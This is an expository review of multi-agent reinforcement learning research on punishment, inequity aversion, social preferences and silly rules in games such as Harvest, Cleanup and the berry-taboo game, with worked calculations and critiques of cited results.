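The agents may be right not to punish, because punishing doesn't increase their own reward. Or punishing may increase their reward in the long run, but their algorithm fails to learn it. A designer who thinks the incentive is missing would change the rewards, while one who thinks the algorithm is at fault would change the algorithm.

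There is a good case that agents lack an incentive to punish. At the 1-for-50 ratio worked out earlier, a fine that saves a small patch returns several apples to the punisher over the episode but only 0.4 of an apple after discounting. Never firing is then the right policy for an algorithm that maximises discounted reward. The learning algorithms can also produce restraint when it is rewarded. When Guo and colleagues trained agents on the whole group's reward in *SocialJax*, the agents stopped stripping the orchard. This is weaker evidence, because sharing rewards gives agents a reason for restraint without punishment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same algorithm would discover a worthwhile punishment.

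The best evidence that learning can miss a profitable punishment comes from two-player games. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that starts by cooperating and tracks an estimate of how much its partner has gained in total by not cooperating. When the estimate passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the partner gains 1 point from a single defection and loses 2 from a round of joint defection, so one round is enough.

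They prove that if joint cooperation is sufficiently better for the partner than joint defection, a fully informed partner does best to cooperate whenever this agent is cooperating. A policy that punishes can therefore serve an agent better than permanent defection, but ordinary selfish training, with each player learning against the other, doesn't produce such a policy.

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem either. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that always defecting remains an equilibrium when both players have memory. An agent whose partner always defects can't do better than defect too, and if it alone started to reward and punish, it would gain nothing until its partner learned to respond. Lerer and Peysakhovich also show that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning can settle on permanent defection more readily than on strategies that sustain cooperation. Each agent is then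 responding well to the other's current behavior, but both do worse than if they cooperated.

Punishment is easier in Lerer and Peysakhovich's games than in Harvest. Their agents punish by withdrawing cooperation and playing selfishly, which is already the best reply to a partner who is defecting, so the punisher doesn't need to accept an immediate loss. With only two players, there are also no bystanders to benefit from the punishment. In a group of five, an agent that withdrew its cooperation by stripping patches would hurt the three innocent agents as much as the offender. The beam avoids this by hitting one agent at a time, but the punisher loses reward by firing it.

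Agents clearly have an incentive to fire a timeout beam, and they learn to do so, but the incentive is to exclude rivals. With a fining beam, the incentive depends largely on the discount factor. At 0.99, an agent loses more reward by firing than it gains from a fine that saves one small patch. Without discounting it gains more than it loses, and the learning obstacles would then be what prevents punishment. The lack of incentive and the learning obstacles are probably both present in the usual experiments, so removing one would leave the other.

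Testing whether more patient agents learn to punish would give a clearer answer in a game with fines than in one with timeouts. A timeout takes a competitor off the map, so agents may use it for that reason alone. Leibo and colleagues found that patient agents fought more even though they had nothing to punish.

### Plain learners on recent test suites

Faster software and newer algorithms have not changed the results much for agents with no added motive. *SocialJax* contains nine games, including three versions of Harvest. In the open version, agents can roam everywhere. The closed version has two rooms, each with one entrance that an agent can defend with its beam. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so two agents must guard it together.

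Guo and colleagues trained agents on these maps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They measured returns and the number of apples left on the map.

| Harvest map | Return, own reward only | Return, shared reward | Apples left, own reward only | Apples left, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
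| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Selfish agents left almost nothing on any map, and walls raised their returns by only a few points. This is surprising because, in Perolat and colleagues' results, an agent could take over a defensible region and keep most of its harvest. The training method may explain some of the difference. In the runs that produced the main training curves in *SocialJax*, all agents share a single network, so they learn the same things at the same time and none can get ahead of the others in learning to guard a room.

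The same selfish agents scored zero in Clean Up but did much better in Coop Mining. In that game, any agent can dig up iron alone for 1 point, but two to four agents that mine a piece of gold within three steps of one another get 8 points each. Selfish agents averaged 446 points, about 60 per cent of the best result with any degree of reward sharing. They can evidently learn to cooperate when the reward is immediate and goes only to the agents that did the work, as with gold, whereas in Clean Up it is delayed and open to everyone.

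*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested plain PPO agents in conditions that should favour punishment. Seven agents shared a Harvest map, and in the main experiments each could see the whole map and therefore every offence. They also had the fining beam, which took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. The agents still ate most of their apples early.

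For comparison, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents that estimate how well the others are doing and credit their own actions with the effects on them. The version that did best in Harvest among those without access to the others' rewards collected twice as much as the plain agents and ate its apples four times later on average. In Clean Up, the plain agents rarely cleaned. So the combination of a cheap, heavy fine and a full view of the map wasn't enough to get restraint from agents that cared only about their own score. (The gap can't be put down to the fines alone, since the comparison agents learned restraint directly and had no need to enforce it.)

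Self-interested learners sometimes approach a good outcome and then do worse. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), independent actor-critic agents in Harvest quickly reached a high collective reward, then settled significantly below that peak. Agents with an added preference for altruism and fairness learned more slowly but did not decline, and they ended training at about that peak level. The independent agents' rise and fall matches the first two phases in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, where a group did fairly well while its members were still unskilled and got worse as they became competent.

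Something similar happens to language-model agents that learn from notes instead of weight updates. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues had such agents play the same game repeatedly, carrying their notes from one trial to the next. In the Cleanup variant, the agents cleaned the river diligently at first, but more and more of them then left it to the others. Their notes suggest a failure of credit assignment. After a trial in which an agent mostly picked apples and scored well, it could credit the score to picking, although the apples were there because others had cleaned the river. In the Harvest variant, the open-source models and OpenAI's GPT models stripped the orchard early in every trial, and it lasted no longer as they gained experience.

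## Inequity aversion: agents that dislike unequal rewards

If agents have no incentive to punish, a designer can create one by changing their training reward. Hughes and colleagues added an intrinsic penalty that applies whenever an agent earns more or less than others. An agent that is behind can then recover some reward by fining those ahead of it. It gets this benefit as soon as its fining beam hits, long before any apples saved by the punishment lead to regrowth.

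### From a theory about people to a training signal

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the penalty in 1999 to explain behaviour in laboratory games that pure self-interest does not predict. In their model, player $i$ of $N$ acts as if its payoff were

$$U^i = r^i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r^j - r^i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r^i - r^j, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly a player dislikes earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and $\beta$ sets how strongly it dislikes earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt, though in a learning agent these words refer only to terms in a formula.

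Guilt can make a social dilemma easier to resolve, while envy alone makes it worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Guilt reduces the defector's payoff to $4 - 4\beta$, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if $\beta > 1/4$, so guilt can remove greed. Envy reduces the betrayed cooperator's payoff from 0 to $-4\alpha$, which gives players even more reason to fear cooperating. Envy can help only if the game gives players a way to reduce each other's payoffs.

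In a video game, rewards arrive at different moments. If one agent eats at step 10 and another at step 11, a step-by-step comparison would find them unequal both times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare decaying traces of past reward:

$$e^i_t = \gamma\lambda\, e^i_{t-1} + r^i_t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the trace fades. The agent then trains on

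$$u^i_t = r^i_t - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e^j_t - e^i_t, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e^i_t - e^j_t, 0).$$

The last term of the equation in the original paper mistakenly has $e_j$ in place of $e_i$. As printed, it subtracts the other agent's trace from itself, so the guilt penalty would always be zero. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct version, which matches Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

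Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which weight envy a hundred times as heavily as guilt. Every agent can see every other agent's trace at every step.

### What an envious agent gains by fining

Suppose an agent in a group of five has a trace of 2, and the others have traces of 10, 2, 2 and 2. Only one agent is ahead, by 8, so the envy penalty is $\frac{5}{4} \times 8 = 10$.

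The agent now fines the richest one. Its own trace falls to 1 because firing costs a point, and the target's trace falls to $-40$. The other three agents are now ahead by 1 each, so the penalty is $\frac{5}{4} \times 3 = 3.75$. The agent has cut its penalty by 6.25 for a fee of 1, a subjective gain of 5.25, even if the target never changes its behaviour. (Adding guilt at $\beta = 0.05$ would take about half a point off this gain, since the agent is now 41 ahead of its target.)

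The fee also puts the agent behind everyone it didn't fine. With three such agents, fining is immediately worthwhile only if the target is ahead by more than 3.8. After the first fine, the agent in the example therefore has no immediate reason to fine any of the three that are ahead of it by 1.

The relief a punisher gets from fining another agent is also temporary. The appendix to *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a trace keeps 89 per cent of its size from one step to the next. A target that kept eating an apple at every step would need about 15 steps to bring its trace from $-40$ back above zero, and soon after that the punisher would gain from fining it again.

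In the example, a fine of 9 points would have closed the gap as well as one of 50. The other 41 points give the envious agent no immediate benefit, but the group loses them.

Envy doesn't remove the second-order free-rider problem either. If another agent does the zapping, an equally envious bystander with a trace of 2 is relieved of its whole penalty of 10 without giving up any reward. But an agent that expects nobody else to act still gains 5.25 by zapping alone. The gain is immediate, so the learning algorithm can easily connect it with the zap.

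### One enforcer in Harvest

In Harvest, the envy penalty raised collective return, apples eaten and sustainability above selfish agents' levels by much more than guilt did. It worked even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the orchard lasted.

A single enforcer can be enough to deter overharvesting because the fine is so heavy. Given the one-in-fifty threshold worked out earlier, the enforcer can miss most offences and overharvesting will still reduce an agent's reward on average.

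When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy penalty so that it no longer coincided with the overeating, effective policing did not develop. They take this as evidence that inequity aversion works by solving a credit-assignment problem. The agent doesn't have to discover that an apple eaten now means fewer apples later, because the penalty arrives while the other agent is eating.

Hughes and colleagues call this way of saving the orchard "grossly inefficient" because the group loses a huge number of points to fines, and they compare it to the waste in laboratory games with people. The group loses 51 points for each hit, so if an enforcer fines once every hundred steps, the group loses 510 points an episode.

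### Guilt without punishment in Cleanup

The envy penalty did not help in Cleanup. Agents that clean the river earn less than the free-riders eating in the field, so envy does give them a reason to fine the right agents. But a fine only makes the target's current behavior less attractive. That is enough in Harvest, where the target only has to stop what it is doing, but in Cleanup the target has to go to the river and clean. Hughes and colleagues note that punishment may help agents explore new policies but doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

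Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup without using punishment. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for others to eat. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, as it had with envy.

A small guilt weight has a larger effect than it appears to because the penalty recurs at every step while the trace lasts. An apple that puts an agent ahead of all four others brings a penalty of 0.05 points at first and somewhat less at each later step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, these penalties add up to about 0.46 points, nearly half the value of the apple. For guilt to cancel the apple's whole value, the trace would have to keep more than 95 per cent of its size at each step.

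Hughes and colleagues also checked that guilt makes agents generous when there is no orchard to preserve, using two variants of the two-room button game described earlier. In one, the richer player could press a button to add apples to the other room without losing any of its own. In the other, the button sent the player's own uneaten apples there. Selfish agents ignored both buttons, while guilty agents pressed them significantly more often, even in the second variant, where pressing could only lose them apples.

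In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. An agent's reward lead depends on which apples happen to be nearby, and this changes quickly, so the penalty is only weakly related to whether the agent is overharvesting.

Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit and that nearly the whole group must have the trait before cooperation holds. A selfish agent among four guilty ones can stay in the field and eat while they clean. Guilt gives the cleaners no reason to fine it, because they don't have more reward than anyone else.

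### The Schelling-diagram argument

The appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper explains these results with a simplified Schelling diagram. In the short term, every cooperator earns $c$ and every defector earns $d$, with $d > c$. If $x$ of the $N$ agents cooperate, the average payoff is

$$\bar{R} = d - (d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

The appendix swaps the meanings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it is clearer to use new letters. Let $g$ be the strength of guilt. A defector is ahead of the average, so its payoff becomes

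$$\tilde{D} = d - g(d - \bar{R}) = d - g(d-c)\frac{x}{N}.$$

A cooperator is never ahead and still gets $c$, so cooperating gives a higher payoff once the share of cooperators, $x/N$, is above $1/g$. With $g = 2$, more than half the group must cooperate. Below that share, guilt is too weak to make defectors switch, so it can sustain existing cooperation but can't start it. The argument also needs $g > 1$, although the appendix requires only $g > 0$.

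For envy, let $h_C$ be the strength of the loss to a cooperator and $h_D$ the strength of the loss to a defector, including what fines do to it:

$$\tilde{C} = c - h_C(\bar{R} - c), \qquad \tilde{D} = d - h_D(\bar{R} - c).$$

Since $\bar{R} - c = (d-c)(1 - x/N)$, cooperating pays better when

$$(h_D - h_C)\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right) > 1.$$

This condition is easiest to satisfy when nobody cooperates. If $h_D - h_C$ is 2, cooperation is the better choice until half the group cooperates, and beyond that defection is better. The gap that drives the policing shrinks as cooperation spreads, so the group settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors. The appendix's stated condition, $h_D > h_C > 0$, is again too weak, because defection is better whatever the others do unless $h_D - h_C$ is more than 1.

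Envy can thus start cooperation in a group of defectors, while guilt needs a group that already contains some cooperators. Hughes and colleagues use this difference to explain why envy works in Harvest and guilt works in Cleanup. Agents in Harvest first learn to eat everything, whereas the earliest behaviour in Cleanup includes some cooperation, presumably because nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned.

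The argument for envy assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Without that assumption, there is no reason for $h_D$ to be larger than $h_C$. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to believe it: in Harvest, avoiding the enforcer may itself amount to cooperating, as mentioned earlier, and enforcers have a motive to leave one another alone because a fellow enforcer might retaliate. Both reasons are plausible, but the Harvest results they report are group totals, which don't show which agents were fined.

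### Deterrence or envy?

The fines may go to the wrong agents, because the penalty in the formula depends on how much others have recently earned, not on how they earned it. Suppose that agent A has just eaten five apples from a full patch, where they will soon grow back, agent B has just eaten the last apple of another patch, and everyone else has a trace of zero. An envious agent gains 1.5 by fining A but loses 3.5 by fining B, even though B deprived the group of about 37 future apples, based on the earlier calculation for a small patch.

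Fining high earners can still protect an orchard, because they are often the ones overharvesting it. The fines are costly punishment if the rule being enforced is "don't earn more than me", but if the rule is "leave the last apple", some of them fall on agents who didn't break it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the enforcer deters the others or only lowers their rewards. The worked example suggests that it only lowers their rewards, since the agent comes out 5.25 ahead whether or not its target learns anything. So does the two-room game, where envious agents removed a richer player's apples for no gain. But the selfish agents in Harvest must have changed their behaviour, because otherwise the group could not have eaten more apples over a longer time.

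These explanations can both be true, since envy explains why the enforcer fines its target and deterrence explains why the orchard lasts. The difference matters to a designer because an agent that fines out of envy has no reason to stop when deterrence isn't working, or when its target is ahead for an innocent reason. One way to tell the two motives apart would be to stop the target from learning. An agent that fines only to deter would eventually stop, while an envious agent would continue for as long as its target stayed ahead.

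### When the higher earner has done nothing wrong

Demir and colleagues tested groups in which agents could be ahead without having done anything wrong. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. If only total years are compared, the betrayer looks like the victim, so an inequity-averse betrayer would envy the partner it betrayed.

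They then built a version of Harvest in which five agents got 1.5 points per apple and the other five got 0.5. An agent hit by the beam was put in a 25-step timeout. Inequity aversion had helped in the ordinary version of the game, where all agents get the same reward per apple. In the unequal version, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples.

The formula put the low-reward agents in a bad position. Suppose that all ten agents eat one apple each, with the weight $\alpha = 3$ that Demir and colleagues used in Harvest. A low-reward agent earns 0.5 points and falls 1 point behind each of five others, so its penalty is $\frac{3}{9} \times 5 \approx 1.7$. Its net reward is about $-1.2$, even though it behaved exactly like the others.

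Demir and colleagues tried three changes. They rescaled each agent's trace to run from the lowest to the highest value it had reached so far, so that agents are compared by how well they are doing relative to their own past. They gave a heavier social penalty to agents with more influence over the game. Finally, they let agents read only the traces of those in view and pass on what they knew about the rest, instead of showing every agent everyone's trace. Together, these changes reduced zapping in the unequal Harvest, and both types of agent cooperated. The designer still has to decide beforehand which agents should get the heavier penalty, but Demir and colleagues suggest future agents could learn this.

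### When every agent is envious

One envious agent among four selfish ones can police an orchard, but a group of only envious agents is riskier. The agent fined in the worked example now has a trace of $-40$, which puts it more than 40 points behind each of the others. If it also had an envy weight of 5, its envy penalty would be about 209. It could cut that penalty by nearly 50, for a fee of 1, by fining any one of the others, including those that had nothing to do with its own fine.

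Mohamed and colleagues retested the inequity-averse agent in their seven-player Harvest, this time letting the agents see one another's rewards. The inequity-averse agents had an average collective return of $-1{,}935$, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues report that the inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

That average is misleading by itself. Its 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 4,576, almost exactly what eight runs would give if seven ended near zero and one near $-15{,}500$. At 51 points a hit, that one run would have had about 300 hits per episode. If so, the agents fined each other repeatedly in one run and stopped eating in the other seven. Both outcomes are worse than selfishness. They are also far from the result of Hughes and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in the number of agents, the learning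 algorithm and the field of view, so it's hard to say what caused the change.

In Clean Up, the same agents earned a collective return of 964, against 248 for selfish agents. Even there, Mohamed and colleagues had to keep the guilt weight low, because agents with a strong one harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. They attribute this to the trace, which covers only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner, so the guilty agent stops eating.

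Hughes and colleagues had listed the reliance on past outcomes as a limitation. To address this, Mohamed and colleagues added an estimate of what another agent is about to earn and had each agent infer the others' rewards from their behaviour. With both changes, the collective return in Clean Up rose to 1,353, and the poorest agent's return rose from 96 to 252. But when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the estimates of future earnings became unreliable and cooperation broke down.

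### Caring about others instead of comparing

Other researchers have given agents preferences that produce cooperation without much punishment. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used an idea from social psychology called social value orientation. An agent's reward angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right),$$

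and the agent loses reward in proportion to how far this angle is from a target. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with a target of 45° wants equal shares, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything.

The 45° agents would react very differently from inequity-averse ones to a beam that fines, although McKee and colleagues liken the two. The agent with a trace of 2, among others with 10, 2, 2 and 2, has an angle of about 63° because the others average 4. That is 18° from its target. If it fines the richest, the others' average falls to $-8.5$ and its own trace to 1, so its angle becomes about $-83°$, or 128° from the target. The fine makes the agent much worse off because, under this preference, being ahead is as bad as being behind. Hughes and colleagues' enforcer, by contrast, fires because its envy is strong and its guilt is weak.

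A timeout can still be worthwhile because it doesn't push its target's earnings far below zero. In Demir and colleagues' unequal Harvest, low- and high-reward agents with social value orientation zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents deliberately targeted them.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets were spread around an average. The games were Cleanup and a version of Harvest with fully separate patches, both with the usual fining beam.

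| Target angle | Harvest, uniform | Harvest, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Agents that preferred equal shares earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Their target, a reward angle of 45°, is met equally well whether everyone has one apple or a hundred, so a preference for equality alone gives them little reason to clean. The comparison is a bit unfair to these agents, because McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the social term by testing it on uniform groups of altruists.

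Uniform altruists earned more in total, but a few agents ended up with most of the reward while the rest worked for them. Their equality score was therefore only 0.29 in Harvest and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for mixed populations averaging 75°.

Punishment played little part in this. The selfish populations fired a lot at the start of training, which pushed their returns below zero, and then learned to stop. In a mixed population that did well, the agents with higher targets left the last apples alone more often, kept further away from other agents and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to leave to clean while there were still apples to eat.

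*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines concern for others with a taste for equality, and it uses expected future returns instead of past rewards. With two agents whose returns are $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, each maximises

$$u = \left(0.3\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + 0.7\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 1$ the formula is a plain weighted sum, and the lower $\rho$ is, the more inequality reduces the agent's utility. In Cleanup, with $\rho = 0.2$, an agent values a return of 10 for each player at 10, but a return of 20 for itself and 0 for the other player at 0.05. A variant of the formula handles negative returns.

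The researchers made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. The group earned about 310 points an episode, compared with about 140 for inequity-averse pairs and 120 for selfish ones. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned about 430 points, compared with about 490 for selfish ones. This result comes from a single run per method, but it is another case in which Hughes and colleagues' enforcer did not succeed in a different setup.

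All the agents in Cleanup, including the inequity-averse ones, fired often at first and soon learned not to. The paper lists as a limitation that its altruistic agents tend not to punish free-riders, but one would expect this from their preferences. An agent that weights its partner's return at 0.7 counts most of a 50-point fine on its partner as its own loss. It has reason to fire only if the fine brings the two of them far more than it costs, which is close to the group's break-even point. Such agents would waste few points on fines, but they would also be slow to fine a selfish newcomer, and so might be as easy to exploit as the guilty agents in Cleanup.

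## Enforcing a rule supplied by the environment

In Harvest, every enforcer is also a victim, because an offender that strips a patch takes apples the enforcer could have eaten later. People also punish offences that did not harm them, which is called third-party punishment. Köster and colleagues designed the berry game to study how agents learn this behaviour. Eating the wrong berry harms only the eater, so any agent that punishes the offence is a third party.

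The game also gives the punisher a net 15 points for each correct hit, so an agent needs neither envy nor altruism to punish. The remaining questions are whether agents can learn to earn this reward and whether the others then learn to avoid the forbidden berries.

### Poison with a delay

Each population has twelve agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them play in each 1,000-step episode. They forage on a map of 33 by 12 squares for berries of 24 colours, which grow back so quickly that agents do not compete for them. The poison in the pink berries takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats one, at which point other berries lose most of their value to that agent. The screen does not show an agent whether it is poisoned.

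An agent that knew about the poison would avoid it, since eating berries of another colour instead gives up almost nothing. So agents here have the incentive that may be missing in Harvest, and the difficulty is credit assignment. Agents learn from sequences of 100 steps, which is as long as the poison's delay, so eating the poison and eating the first devalued berry never fall in the same sequence. The network can connect them only by remembering the pink berry and learning to expect less reward after eating one.

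A taboo makes the bad consequence come sooner, because an agent that eats a forbidden berry looks a different colour to the others, and any of them can then fine it. Offenders can't see their own marks, so they find out that they broke a rule only from how the others treat them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier manuscript of the article, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, that a mark visible to the offender would make the credit-assignment problem trivial.

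Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules.

| Rules | Colours that mark the eater | Populations | Time spent poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taboo | None | 5 | Doesn't fall |
| One taboo | The poisonous colour | 15 | Falls |
| Two taboos | The poisonous colour and one harmless colour | 15 | Falls further |

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison in about a billion training steps (a million episodes). With either set of taboos they did learn, and after the initial learning period their groups earned more than groups without taboos, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

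### Punishing before complying

Untrained agents fire at random. Given the beam's rewards and penalties, an agent that ignores colour loses points on average unless more than four in seven of its targets carry the mark. The agents soon stopped hitting unmarked targets, and the group's return rose quickly. This misdirected punishment fell fastest in the populations without taboos, where hitting a target never gains points.

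Next, hits on marked agents increased steeply as the agents learned to recognise, chase and hit offenders. The agents began to leave the forbidden berries alone only after this. Punishment then declined because there were fewer offenders to hit.

Agents spent steadily less time marked, but this alone doesn't show that they were complying, since better enforcers also remove marks sooner. The number of taboo berries eaten is a better guide to compliance, and it fell together with the number of hits.

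The order makes sense for agents that learn by trial and error. When the other agents aim poorly, a beginner that eats a pink berry may go unpunished, or may be fined too late to tell why. Skilled enforcers fine it quickly and almost every time, so it can more easily learn to connect the fine with the berry.

### Why a pointless rule helped

For a good part of training, the groups with two taboos earned the most, although one would expect the second taboo to make a group poorer. Every hit takes points from the group, and hitting an agent for eating a harmless berry brings the group no direct benefit.

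Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared collective return between the 15 populations with one taboo and the 15 with two. The second taboo raised it significantly in the fourth period ($t(28) = 3.94$, $p = 0.0005$), the fifth ($t(28) = 3.26$, $p = 0.003$) and the sixth ($t(28) = 2.43$, $p = 0.022$). The difference in the sixth period doesn't survive a correction for making ten comparisons, which requires $p$ below 0.005. (These figures come from the 2022 article. The 2021 manuscript gives the same test results but places the two strongest one period earlier.)

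Their explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. If all 24 colours are equally common, a beginner that eats at random gets its first mark after 24 berries on average with one taboo, and after 12 with two. With more marked agents around, a random shot is more likely to earn the bounty, so agents discover it sooner. A marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate, so whatever an agent learns by chasing one kind of offender works on the other. But an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately.

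In many game-theory models a player chooses "punish" from a list, so practice can't matter. Köster and colleagues say they could find the effect of practice only because their agents have to learn how to punish.

They offer two kinds of evidence for the explanation. The first is a correlation across populations. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth ($r = -0.79$). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$; in the 2021 manuscript, $r = -0.5$, $p = 0.057$).

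They also tested agents alone by copying each one at 20 points during training, putting the copy in a room containing only one object for up to 30 steps, and timing how long the copy took to eat or zap the object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat a pink berry. Early zapping again correlated with later avoidance, strongly with one taboo ($r = -0.86$) and less clearly with two ($r = -0.46$, $p = 0.085$).

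The correlations are weak evidence that practice at punishing is the cause. A population that learns everything quickly would punish well early on and avoid poison later, even if neither caused the other. Testing agents alone shows that they respond to the berry itself, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the researchers decided which populations got the second taboo. It shows that the taboo helped, though not necessarily by giving practice. Training beginners among agents that are already expert enforcers could test this. If the second taboo helps only by giving practice at punishing, it should make no difference to those beginners.

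The explanation also doesn't require the extra rule to be silly. A taboo on a second poisonous berry would give the agents the same practice and protect them from the poison. Köster and colleagues reply in the 2021 manuscript that useful rules are harder to come by, because somebody first has to find out what causes the harm, whereas a group can make up a silly rule whenever it needs one.

### Gains in mid-training

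In the 2020 version of the study, the second taboo raised collective return only in the middle of training, and the same is true in the later versions. Later in training, the agents with two taboos were still better at avoiding poison, but their groups no longer earned a higher return. Köster and colleagues suggest in the 2021 manuscript that the cost of upholding a useless rule may have cancelled the gain, or that the agents may have avoided poison clumsily, for example by moving more slowly. They regard these costs as a strong argument against silly rules being useful in the real world.

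According to the 2020 version, the second taboo also made agents learn to punish offenders and obey the taboos faster and more stably. The learning curves in the 2022 article are consistent with this. Late in training, the populations with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than those with one, despite having twice as many colours to avoid.

### Silly rules as a source of information

The phrase "silly rule" comes from Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), who argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that such rules help a group for a different reason. They call a rule important if one agent's compliance directly benefits another, and silly if it doesn't. (By this definition, even the taboo on the poisonous berry is silly, since an agent that obeys it benefits only itself. Köster and colleagues use "silly" for rules with no direct effect on anyone's welfare.)

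The main example comes from ethnographic work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows and keep the arrows warm, neither of which seems to make them fly better. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 and used nine. The one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, is mocked and doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

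In the model, members of a group meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of an offence and the other is a bystander. Some members always punish when they are bystanders and the rest never do. An outsider breaks the rule only if the bystander isn't a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the outsider's choice doesn't affect the victim's score. Punishers lose a small number of points $c$ in every meeting to signal their type. Any member can leave for good and receive nothing from then on.

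Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the bystanders they meet. A silly rule lets them observe a bystander at no risk, because the victim loses nothing even if the outsider breaks the rule. If a share $d$ of all meetings involves silly rules, there are $1/(1-d)$ meetings for every one that involves an important rule. At $d = 0.9$, members observe ten bystanders for each important meeting.

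Extra meetings would normally push the important ones further into the future and so reduce their discounted value. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the discount factor to

$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.9$, for example, $\gamma_d$ is 0.99. The rewards from important meetings then have the same expected value no matter how many silly rules there are.

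They simulated groups of 100 members, 1,000 groups at each setting. When 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, silly rules only did harm. A member is the victim half the time and then gains 0.2 points on average from an important meeting, so a punisher comes out ahead only if

$$c < 0.1\,(1-d).$$

At a cost of 0.02, this fails once more than 80 per cent of meetings are about silly rules. In simulations at that cost, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while groups with the fewest kept their members.

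The results changed when members were less certain how many others would punish. The true share of punishers stayed at 60 per cent and the members' average estimate stayed the same, but the weight of that estimate fell from 50 observations to 2. With the lower weight, a single meeting with a non-punisher reduces the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. With the original weight, it would take eleven such meetings in a row to bring the estimate below one half. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of groups with $d = 0.9$ survived 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before settling.

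Silly rules also helped members leave a group that had too few punishers. When the true share of punishers was only 40 per cent, members who stayed lost points on average, and the groups with many silly rules broke up soonest.

In this model nobody has to learn how to punish. Members learn from silly rules how many others are willing to punish, whereas in the berry game silly rules give beginners practice at punishing. Both effects could occur in the same society, and both depend on members losing little by upholding silly rules.

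### What the design settles in advance

The bounty reverses the incentive behind the second-order free-rider problem. In the berry game, an agent that leaves an offender to someone else loses the chance to earn the bounty, and since the mark disappears after one hit, agents have a reason to hit the offender first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also set the problem aside by assuming that their punishers punish.

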